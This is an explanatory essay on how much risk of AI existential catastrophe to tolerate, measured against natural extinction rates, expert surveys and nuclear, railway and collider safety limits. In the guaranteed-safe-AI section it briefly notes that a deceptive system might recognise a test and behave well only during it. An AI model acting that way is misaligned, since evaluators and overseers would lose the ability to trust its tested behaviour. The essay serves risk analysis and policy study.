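# How much risk of AI catastrophe to tolerate, compared with natural risk, the risks AI could reduce, and rival developers

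## What a tolerable probability of AI catastrophe is measured against

A risk threshold is the highest probability of some harm that a society, regulator or company will accept from an activity. Makers of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices work under such limits. Some AI researchers want one for advanced AI because they think that systems more capable than people could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. The proposed thresholds differ by orders of magnitude, mostly because their supporters compare AI with different things: asteroids and supervolcanoes, the safety standards of other industries, the wars and pandemics that AI might help prevent, deaths from disease, or whatever a competitor is about to release.

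### Certifying a number and choosing one

The need to specify a tolerable probability is easiest to see in guaranteed safe AI, a family of engineering methods meant to certify AI systems much as other dangerous machines are certified. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs change the world, including how unsure the modellers are. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check whether the system meets the specification, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. At best, the certificate proves that the system never violates the specification. Failing that, it can give an upper bound on the probability of a violation. One of the paper's examples is a system for screening DNA orders. The world model relates molecular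 structures to disease, and the risk of harmful use must be shown to stay below a bound that somebody has specified in advance.

Dalrymple and colleagues prefer this to testing alone because testers can miss a failure, and because a deceptive system might recognise the test and behave well only during it. But the certificate depends on a world model that, as they note, may be wrong. If the probability of error is at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps supports a confidence of only $(1-\epsilon)^n$ that the real system will comply. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million and 10,000 steps, that is about 99%, so even a flawless proof leaves a chance of up to about 1% that the system will not comply.

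None of this sets the bound itself. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and they write that the specification should encode "societal risk criteria", ideally settled by collective deliberation. Their definition contains no figure. An engineer could use the same mathematics to certify a one-in-a-billion or a one-in-ten chance of disaster, but engineering can't determine which is acceptable.

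### The terms

*Existential catastrophe* means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would count even if it killed few people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes this from catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, as the 1918 influenza pandemic did. In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two long-standing critics of environmental doom forecasts, who disclaim any expertise in AI, object to judging AI safety by extinction at all, because a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even with survivors. They have a point that the target is narrow. A limit on existential catastrophe alone would permit a great deal of death, so a regulator would need other limits as well.

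A *hazard rate* is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. For example, about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, which corresponds to a steady hazard rate of about 2.8% a year. The *natural extinction rate* is the yearly probability of human extinction from causes that humans did not create, such as an asteroid impact. *Background risk* is a looser term for the catastrophe risk that would exist without the AI system. Some writers include only natural causes in it. Others add nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which makes the total far larger on most estimates.

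*State risk* accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, each year that countries keep nuclear arsenals brings another chance of nuclear war. *Transition risk* arises once, when the world passes from one condition to another, as when a developer first switches on a system that it could not stop if the system turned out to be hostile. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who drew the distinction, calls transition risk "step risk".

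*Absolute risk* is the total probability of catastrophe. *Marginal risk* is the risk with a system minus the risk under a stated *baseline*, the situation without that system. If the chance of catastrophe is 3% with a new model and 2% without it, the absolute risk is 3% and the marginal risk is one percentage point. Marginal risk can vary a good deal with the choice of baseline. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked forecasters for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of all people within a five-year period. For the years to 2100, the median expert gave 10% if AI progress is rapid by 2030 and 2% if it is slow. Rapid progress therefore adds eight percentage points against a baseline of slow progress and ten against a baseline with no AI, or fewer than ten if AI would also have prevented some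 other disaster. Companies have used other baselines. Anthropic's 2023 safety levels, as Dalrymple and colleagues summarise them, compared a model's contribution to misuse with what people could already get from search engines and textbooks.

### Converting between yearly, per-century and one-off risks

Published figures come in different units, and a stranger to the subject can easily compare a yearly rate with a lifetime total by mistake. Let $h$ be a constant yearly hazard rate. The chance of getting through one year is $1-h$, the chance of getting through $t$ years is $(1-h)^t$, and the probability of a catastrophe somewhere in those years is therefore

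$$P = 1-(1-h)^t$$

When $P$ is small, this is very nearly $h \times t$, so multiplication or division is enough to convert between annual and longer-term risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the fossil record and the known history of impacts and eruptions to estimate a natural extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year. The approximation is inaccurate for large risks: a hazard of 1% a year produces a 63% risk over a century, whereas multiplication would give 100%.

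The same formula turns a single gamble into years of natural risk. For a one-off probability $p$, set $(1-h)^t = 1-p$ and solve for $t$:

$$t = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-h)}$$

If the natural risk $h$ is one in a million per year, a 1% risk of AI catastrophe equals about 10,050 years of natural risk, usually rounded to 10,000. That is nearly twice as long as writing has existed.

| One-off probability of extinction | Years of natural risk with the same total |
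|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 1% | about 10,000 |
| 10% | about 105,000 |
| 50% | about 690,000 |

Ten thousand years of natural risk and a developer's 1% gamble carry the same total probability, but they distribute it differently. The natural risk is spread over about four hundred generations, while the gamble puts all of it on the people alive that day and everyone who would have come after them. A limit must also specify whether it applies to each system or to each year. If a regulator allows a one-in-a-million risk per system and developers release fifty systems in a year, the yearly total is about fifty in a million, provided the failures are independent.

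### How high current estimates are

There are no past extinctions by AI to count, so every figure here is a judgement. The longest-running series of estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts collected answers for the survey's fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Researchers gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

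The survey question covered humanity surviving without power as well as extinction, but people often shorten the result to extinction alone. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI with present methods, described it as a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all". Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

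The median doubled from 5% a year earlier, but the mean moved much less, from the 16.2% that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported for the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A small shift in opinion could have moved the median from one round number to the next, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. In the newer survey, with its three versions of the question pooled, only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more.

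Several prominent researchers have estimated the chance of AI catastrophe within a set period. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. His earlier figure, in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, was 10 to 20% within thirty years. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) lists higher estimates, including about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no time horizon,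 and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more cautious. Its median probability of a disaster by 2100 that kills more than 10% of people within five years was 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress. Extinction would nearly always meet that definition, so a consistent forecaster should not give it a higher probability. This limit does not apply to a permanent loss of control, which might kill nobody.

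Others reject the exercise. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told TVW that he considers fears of an AI takeover overblown and worries more about a few actors controlling AI. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. In the same report, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one commonly proposed route to catastrophe, an AI-designed virus, because so many steps in making it would have to succeed in the right order. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a similar division among 50 Nordic researchers and experts whom the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled on the risk before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology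 put it at 60 to 80%, some respondents called it low, and some would not give a number.

Nearly all of the stated figures are far higher than the natural rate. A 10% risk over a decade, spread evenly, is about 1% a year, or ten thousand times the natural rate of one in a million. If the people who say 10% exaggerate a hundredfold, the risk is 0.1% over the decade, which is still a hundred times the natural rate.

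The estimates may be off by more than a factor of a hundred. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the form of the question. Those who saw example odds of other rare events gave much lower numbers. An error of that size would put a 10% estimate below the natural rate. Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers are so easily swayed, because they are trained to work with quantities and because respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures. But their own survey has a smaller inconsistency of the same sort. The median for catastrophe from "future AI advances" was 5%, and for catastrophe from human inability to control advanced AI it was 10%, although the second event is more or less a special case of the first. Different random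 groups answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the wording plainly changed the answers by at least a factor of two. The claim that AI is riskier than nature can still hold despite a difference of that size, because it only requires the estimates to be right to within a factor of about ten thousand. They probably are, though this is not certain.

### The candidate anchors

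If the estimates are anywhere near right, a limit at the natural rate would stop development of the most advanced systems until someone could show that they were thousands of times safer than many experts now believe. Much of the debate about anchors is over whether that is the correct result.

A *fixed ceiling* is a limit on absolute risk that does not change with other dangers or with what other developers do. A *relative limit* is set by comparison with another risk and changes when that risk does. A limit tied to natural risk is formally relative, but natural risk changes so slowly that the limit behaves like a fixed ceiling. Where AI might bring safety or longer lives, the limit is usually a *break-even risk*, the probability of AI catastrophe at which going ahead and the stated alternative are equally good in a given model. The economist Charles I. Jones, for example, has modelled how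 much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth and longer lives.

| Anchor | What it permits | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction rate | About one in a million per year, or some fraction of that | Writers on AI safety who borrow from nuclear and collider safety, where experts compared new risks with existing ones |
| Other fixed ceiling | Whatever absolute risk a public body sets, whatever rivals do | Dalrymple and colleagues come close, with their call for standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants |
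| Risks AI could remove | A one-time transition risk, up to the break-even point against the state risks that AI would end | Bostrom, and others who expect AI to make the world lastingly safer |
| Deaths AI could prevent | A risk that grows with the number of lives that earlier cures would save or lengthen | Economists and philosophers who give most weight to people alive now; Jones has modelled a version |
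| Rivals' systems | Any system that adds little to the danger from systems already in use or about to appear, however great that danger is | Several AI companies, in parts of their own safety policies |

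## The natural extinction rate as a limit for AI risk

People have always lived with some chance that an asteroid, a volcano or a disease would kill everyone. Supporters of a natural-rate limit think AI should add at most a small fraction of that chance, perhaps a hundredth.

The best argument for this starts from how long humanity can expect to last. At a constant yearly extinction rate $m$, expected survival is $1/m$ years, so Ord's estimate of one in a million gives a million years. If AI permanently adds a further hazard of $f \times m$ per year, the expectation falls to

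$$\frac{1}{m(1+f)}$$

Humanity loses about 1% of its expected future if $f$ is one hundredth, and half if $f$ is one. An AI hazard of 1% a year would leave an expected future of about a century. People who disagree about how good the future will be can still agree on these proportions. Setting the limit doesn't require a forecast of AI's benefits, and a developer can't loosen it by pointing to a rival. The limit is also fairly easy to justify to the people who bear the risk, most of whom never agreed to it, because it leaves their prospects almost unchanged.

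All of this needs a value for $m$, and there are no past human extinctions to count.

### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have already survived to bound the natural extinction rate. If the yearly chance of natural extinction has always been $m$, humanity survives $T$ years with probability $(1-m)^T$, which is very nearly $e^{-mT}$. Fossils from Ethiopia date anatomically modern humans to about 195,000 years ago, so we can set $T$ to 200,000 and test different values of $m$.

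| Yearly natural extinction rate | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in 1.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 490 million |

To get a bound, run the calculation backwards. Pick a survival chance $L$ that seems too small to believe, and solve for the rate:

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/L)}{T}$$

For $L$ at one in a million, $m$ is 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,500, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues round to 1 in 14,000 and treat as a nearly certain bound. For $L$ at one in ten, $m$ is 1 in 87,000, their "likely" bound. Dating humanity's start earlier makes the bound tighter. The likely bound is 1 in 137,000 if the starting point is a Moroccan fossil from about 315,000 years ago, and 1 in 870,000 if it is the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago. All of these figures are calculated correctly.

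The 10% is the chance of surviving this long if the rate were 1 in 87,000. How likely the rate is to be that high also depends on what one believed before looking at the fossils. Someone who began by treating all rates as equally plausible would end up 90% sure that the true rate is lower, while someone who already strongly suspected that the natural extinction rate is high would be less sure. The 1 in 14,000 figure is much safer, because only an extreme prior belief would outweigh odds of a million to one.

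The genus figure has a different weakness, because it reflects the risk of every human species dying out, which is lower than the risk of a single species dying out. Several human species died out during those two million years while the genus survived.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore compared their bounds with evidence from elsewhere. Fossil studies put the median extinction rate for mammals at up to 1.8 per million species-years, and some put it well below one. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median lifespan of a hominin species, corrected for gaps in the fossil record, is about 970,000 years. Mass extinctions are rarer. There have been five major ones in 541 million years, or eighteen counting the lesser ones, which is about one every 30 million years. All of these rates are below 1 in 87,000 per year, and the mammal and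 hominin rates cluster within a factor of a few of one in a million.

Volcanoes are the one awkward comparison. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, far more often than the likely bound would allow if each ended humanity. Evidently, humanity can survive them. The Toba eruption in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago was the largest in two million years, yet communities in South Africa did well before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time.

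### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Humanity's survival so far may not show that natural extinction risk is low. If natural disasters had wiped humans out, nobody would be here to do the calculation, so anyone who does it will find an unbroken record of survival however dangerous the world is. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raised this objection in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* against earlier reassurances about planet-destroying events. To avoid relying on Earth's survival, they used the ages of planets to derive an upper bound of one such event per billion years. But that bound applies only to the destruction of whole planets, so it doesn't limit the risk from an asteroid that would kill all humans but leave Earth intact.

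Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure the effect for human extinction. They supposed that a species must pass some further step, such as language or science, before it can study its own past, and they modelled the timing of that step in four ways. In the simplest, the step happens by chance at a constant rate. Even if it would normally take billions of years, the near-certain bound only loosens from about 1 in 14,500 to about 1 in 12,000. The bound moves so little because, when the extinction rate is high, the few species that pass the step do so early. If extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science typically takes a million, for example, those that get science will get it after about 1,000 years and look back on a short past. Humans have a long past, which is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate.

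The bias becomes serious only if early science is close to impossible. Suppose humans need exactly 195,000 years to become scientists. Then only the last 5,000 years of survival count as evidence, and the near-certain bound weakens to about 1 in 360 per year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible, and point to art and advanced tools in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. I don't think this is strong evidence about how early science could have come, because art is a long way from dating fossils. Their better argument is that, to accept a rigid timetable, we would have to believe that humans were enormously lucky to survive, while ruling out the much smaller luck of an early start to science.

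Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks they should never have made the correction. They took it as given that humans became observers at some point before dying out, and asked what the 200,000 years add to that. But a species that becomes an observer before dying out has already provided evidence that its extinction rate is low. Thomas would count everything we know, namely that humans are alive after $T$ years and have become observers by now. The probability of that is

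$$F(T) \times (1-m)^T$$

where $F(T)$ is the chance that humans have become observers by year $T$, given that they are still alive. $F(T)$ doesn't depend on $m$, so it cancels when one extinction rate is compared with another. What remains is the original formula, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 stands even on the rigid timetable.

Thomas also answers an example from Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which resembles a toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). In the example, each period has a 50% chance of a super-eruption, and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. Survivors will then find eruptions in only one past period in eleven, because $0.05/0.55 = 1/11$, so the record seems to understate the danger by a factor of 5.5. Thomas accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. Humanity would almost never survive a long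 run of periods in such a world, so survivors should suspect that they live in a safer one. The two effects cancel, which makes the observed frequency a fair guide to the risk. A Martian scientist, whose existence never depended on eruptions on Earth, would reach the same estimate from the same rocks.

Thomas concedes that one premise is controversial, the rule that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers there are. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still holds that survival bias hides some natural danger, enough to shorten Earth's habitable future by one or two orders of magnitude in most plausible cases, though that would still leave millions of years. I find Thomas's argument more convincing, but a limit on AI risk hardly depends on who is right, because the extinction rates of other mammals support a similar limit and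 depend little on whether humans exist to measure them.

### From an upper bound to an estimate

A driver who has gone ten years without a crash can rule out a rate of one crash a month, but that doesn't mean the rate is just under one a month. Similarly, 1 in 14,000 is the point at which a natural extinction rate becomes nearly impossible to believe, and it is about seventy times Ord's estimate of the actual rate. A regulator who treated it as the background rate and allowed AI to match it would be permitting a risk so high that, if humanity had always faced it, our chance of surviving until now would have been about 1 in 1.6 million.

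The same 200,000 years of human survival can yield several central estimates of extinction risk. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) uses an engineering rule that puts the failure rate at $1/(3n)$ after $n$ periods without failure, and gets about 2 in a million per year. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord infers from the record that the risk is below about 1 in 2,000 per century, or 1 in 200,000 per year, before he brings in other evidence.

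Much of that other evidence comes from individual hazards. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives these chances of existential catastrophe in the next century:

| Hazard | Per century | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Stellar explosions | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100 billion |
| All natural risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |

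The asteroid figure is low partly because astronomers have searched for large asteroids. Asteroids at least a kilometre across hit Earth about once in 500,000 years, or 1 in 5,000 per century. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that tracking 95% of them has brought the chance for the coming century down to 1 in 120,000, and that most impacts of that size would probably not cause human extinction. Stars explode close enough to Earth to strip away much of the ozone layer only once in 250 to 500 million years.

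So nearly all of the listed natural risk is volcanic, and the volcanic figure is the least secure. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that volcanologists doubt whether any single eruption could cause human extinction. If Ord's figure for supervolcanoes is a hundred times too high, the three hazards together come to about 1 in 50 million per year. But the list also leaves out undiscovered hazards, which the survival record does cover, and natural pandemics, which Ord estimates separately at 1 in 10,000 per century. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggests that it may be appropriate to remain uncertain about the order of magnitude of such estimates even after much research, and that seems right here. One in a million per year is a reasonable central figure, but the true value could plausibly be fifty times lower.

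Baum mainly objects to the assumption that natural risks have stayed constant. The hazards may not have changed much, but human vulnerability to them has. A solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 comes every century or few, and although it would not have harmed hunter-gatherers, it could now damage power grids and satellites. Baum also counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space exploded or struck and prompted some military reaction. Somebody might have mistaken any of these for a nuclear attack. He cares about the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, and civilisation is only about 10,000 years old. With $T = 10{,}000$, the survival formula gives a likely bound on unrecoverable collapse of 1 in 4,300 per year, twenty times weaker than the one for extinction.

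This matters because an existential catastrophe includes a permanent collapse, and 200,000 years of human survival can't show that such a collapse is rare. But I don't think it is a reason to loosen the limit on AI. As Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out, if modern conditions push a natural hazard to more than twice their bound, most of the resulting risk is human-made. For example, the risk from pandemic disease could exceed 1 in 1,000 per year only if modern life had multiplied the natural danger at least fourteen times. A limit that counted the extra risk would allow more AI risk whenever power grids became more fragile. Baum suggests it may be best to drop the distinction between natural and human-made risk. That may be good advice for planners who want to protect civilisation, but a natural-rate limit depends on the distinction.

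### Whether natural risk is acceptable risk

Even if the natural extinction rate is one in a million, that does not by itself make an equal risk from AI acceptable. Everyone has some natural chance of dying this year, but that doesn't entitle anyone to add an equal chance by contaminating the water.

People don't accept even natural risk when they can reduce it. ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat* describes how NASA tested asteroid defence in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into the asteroid moon Dimorphos, which changed its course. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports Ord's view that humanity's potential is so great that even a very small existential risk can be worth working hard to prevent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also think reducing natural risks may be worth the money. A government that will pay to reduce a risk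 of 1 in 100 million per year can hardly treat a risk of 1 in a million as negligible.

However, the asteroid example is weaker than it looks. Wiblin and colleagues, citing *The Precipice*, report that no proposed deflection method would work on an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction. Deflection missions protect cities and countries, which governments have good reasons to want even if they give no thought to extinction. The surveys of large asteroids are better evidence that people want natural extinction risk to be lower. But people can want a risk to be lower and still live with it, as they do with supervolcanoes because nobody knows how to stop one.

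The natural extinction rate does not by itself show how much AI risk is acceptable. Humanity tolerates natural risk because removing it would be expensive or impossible, whereas developers can remove the risk from an unbuilt AI system by not building it, though this would also give up whatever good the system would have done. Whether avoiding the risk is worth that loss depends on what AI offers, which the natural extinction rate does not measure. Nobody wrongs anybody when a volcano erupts, but a company that risks everyone's lives for its own profit may do so, even at the same odds.

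The argument at the start of this section still holds, because it doesn't depend on natural risk being acceptable. It depends only on the claims that people can't eliminate natural risk soon and that a small addition to it makes little difference to how long humanity can expect to last. This supports a limit at a small fraction of the natural rate but not at the full rate, since a permanent hazard as large as natural risk would halve humanity's expected survival time.

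Critics can still call the limit arbitrary or too strict. Human activity already creates risks that are probably much larger, and a rule against AI adding a hundredth of the natural rate might block something very useful to avoid a risk of one in 100 million per year. One can reply with some force that other people's recklessness is a poor excuse for one's own, but this doesn't show that the limit should be one in 100 million.

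Because the AI limit is a fraction of natural risk, it also falls when natural risk falls, even if AI has become no more dangerous. This could happen if astronomers find the remaining asteroids or engineers learn to prevent volcanic eruptions. A regulator could avoid the problem by using the long-run historical rate and then keeping the limit fixed.

### What share, and over how long a period?

Even if people agree on the natural extinction rate, somebody has to choose what fraction of it to allow as AI risk. Nuclear regulators have set limits at small fractions of the risks people already face, but the survival record gives no reason to prefer a tenth to a thousandth, even though a tenth would allow a hundred times as much risk.

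The limit also depends on the period chosen. Natural risk is a state risk, which builds up over time, while switching on an uncontrollable system is a transition risk, which comes from a single event. Freitas Groff (2023) makes the same distinction and keeps separate estimates for 10 years, for 50 years and for a single event such as the creation of advanced AI. To compare a one-off AI risk with natural risk, a regulator must decide how many years' worth of natural risk a developer may create at once. Each limit below is the total risk that a yearly rate would produce over the period.

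| Yearly rate used | One year | One century | One million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredth of Ord's natural rate | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1% |
| Ord's natural rate | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| The 1 in 14,000 upper bound | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | almost 100% |

These limits range from one in 100 million to near certainty, and a person could describe any of them as "no more than natural risk".

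Some of these limits are easy to reject. The bottom row treats a bound as an estimate. The right-hand column uses the expected lifetime of the species, and would let one developer run a 63% chance of killing everyone because nature will probably do so within a million years anyway. The people who would have lived during those years would get nothing in return. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) warns against a related confusion. Writers on the value of reducing existential risk focus on cumulative risk when they should look at the risk in each period.

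Choosing between a year and a century is harder. If humanity can expect to last another million years, a limit of one in a million allows a developer to cause an expected loss of one year, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows a loss of a hundred. A year seems right if companies will take such gambles every year. A century, roughly a long human life, might be defensible if the gamble happens only once, but I can't find a decisive argument for either.

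A one-off limit has at least one precedent. The physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, was willing to accept a three-in-a-million chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* calls this the only documented attempt to set an acceptable limit for that risk. On Ord's figure, it equals about three years of natural extinction risk. AI Impacts calculates that it also equals about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, and more if future generations are counted.

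Developers of advanced AI would gain little if the limit were based on a century of natural extinction risk instead of a year. Even if the limit were the full century's risk, rather than a fraction of it, it would be 500 times lower than the 5% median chance of catastrophe in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and 1,000 times lower than the 10% median in the round published in 2026. The longer period would help developers only if the surveyed researchers overestimate the risk several hundredfold and someone could show that a system met so low a limit.

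## How nuclear, railway and collider safety have used background risk

Regulators in other industries have already had to choose fractions and periods of this kind, usually with better data than anyone has on AI. Nuclear and railway engineers start from the risk people already face and allow a new machine to add a little to it. Particle physicists have instead mostly used nature as evidence that an experiment cannot cause a catastrophe, because cosmic rays have not caused one in billions of years.

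### Nuclear plants and a thousandth of everyday risk

American law has required "adequate protection" from nuclear accidents since 1954 without defining it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set numerical goals only in 1986, once official inquiries after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had pressed it to explain its safety philosophy. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, gives the two goals the agency adopted. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

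Guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these goals into yearly risk limits of $5\times10^{-7}$ for prompt death and $2\times10^{-6}$ for fatal cancer. Dividing these limits by 0.001 gives the background risks they are based on, about 1 in 2,000 a year for fatal accidents and 1 in 500 for fatal cancer.

The NRC chose 0.1% because it judged that a risk this low would give people near a plant no special concern about living there. It added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant. Many in the industry wanted 1%. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, had suggested a design target of about a hundredth of the minimal risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. That is probably the nearest nuclear precedent for holding AI to a hundredth of natural extinction risk, but Starr meant an individual's chance of dying, and the NRC did not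 adopt his target.

The goals limit the risk to each neighbour, however many neighbours there are. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed this out about the cancer goal in 1985. In 1980 it had proposed separate limits on total deaths, with a risk aversion coefficient of 1.2 to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. If the coefficient is an exponent, as is usual, a thousand deaths in one accident count as $1000^{1.2}$, or about 4,000, and eight billion deaths count as almost a hundred times that number. The 1986 goals contain no such weighting.

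The goals have other gaps. The commission left sabotage out of the 1983 draft because it had no basis for measuring the risk, though it intended to keep that risk very low by other means. The goals are also not the sole basis for licensing a plant. NRC staff rely on limits for the plant itself, such as one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. The policy statement had not changed by 2025. A 2026 rule for new reactors lets applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear*. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that officials revised a proposal on health objectives before finalizing it.

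### Railways and the death rate of children

Minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM, is a rule in the European railway standard EN 50126. It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group. In rich countries people are least likely to die between the ages of about 5 and 15, and the standard puts the rate for that group at $2\times10^{-4}$ per person per year, or 1 in 5,000. A new transport system should not noticeably raise it. To turn that into a limit, engineers assume that each person lives with about 20 technical systems that could kill them, and share the total out equally:

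$$\frac{2\times10^{-4}}{20}=10^{-5}$$

One system may therefore add a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000, which is 5% of a child's baseline risk. For an old person with a 2% chance of dying that year, the same addition is 0.05% of the baseline. Because the rule uses the safest age group as its baseline, it is stricter than one based on average mortality, but its limit is still twenty times the NRC's limit for prompt death.

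The number 20 matters as much as the death rate, but there is much less evidence for it. If people live with a hundred such systems, each should be allowed a risk of only 2 in a million. The rule's usual form also sets a stricter limit for systems that could kill more than about a hundred people in one accident. Railway engineers therefore included an aversion to large disasters in the limit itself, which the NRC did not do in 1986.

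### At least as good as what exists

GAMAB, short for the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the comparable system already in use. It sets no numerical limit of its own. Because the comparison is overall, a designer can accept more risk in one part of a railway in return for less in another. If a city's existing metro kills one passenger per 500 million journeys, a new line can have riskier doors as long as safer signals keep its total death rate no higher than that. *Railway applications*, a European standards report on allocating safety requirements, lists GAMAB and MEM as ways to derive a tolerable hazard rate.

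European Union law contains a similar test. As van Veen (2014) explains in *Is it safe enough?*, anyone who alters the rail system must analyse the risks by a common method. They may show that the risks are acceptable by comparing the system with similar ones, following codes of practice or estimating the risks directly. The European Commission also based its first common safety targets on how safe each country's railways already were, so that no country's railways would become less safe.

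This reasoning assumes, as van Veen states, that the current situation is safe. That is reasonable for railways, which have long accident records and whose passengers know roughly what risk they are accepting. AI has no such record, since the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about much more capable systems. Companies that compare a new AI model with their rivals' models make the same assumption with far less evidence.

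### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to collide gold nuclei in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). One worry was that the collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical speck of matter containing strange quarks. If it were long-lived and negatively charged, it might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter, until the Earth became a ball about 100 metres in radius. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but that his comment still set off a surge of press inquiries.

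Two groups of physicists examined the danger, one for Brookhaven and the other at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Both thought that theory ruled it out, but they also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and if such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should be gone. The CERN group made a similar argument from the rate at which stars explode. For RHIC's planned ten years, the Brookhaven group's bounds on the chance of catastrophe ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions, and the CERN group's main bound was 2 in 100 million. The Brookhaven group had written in a first version, which had weaker bounds, that even a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

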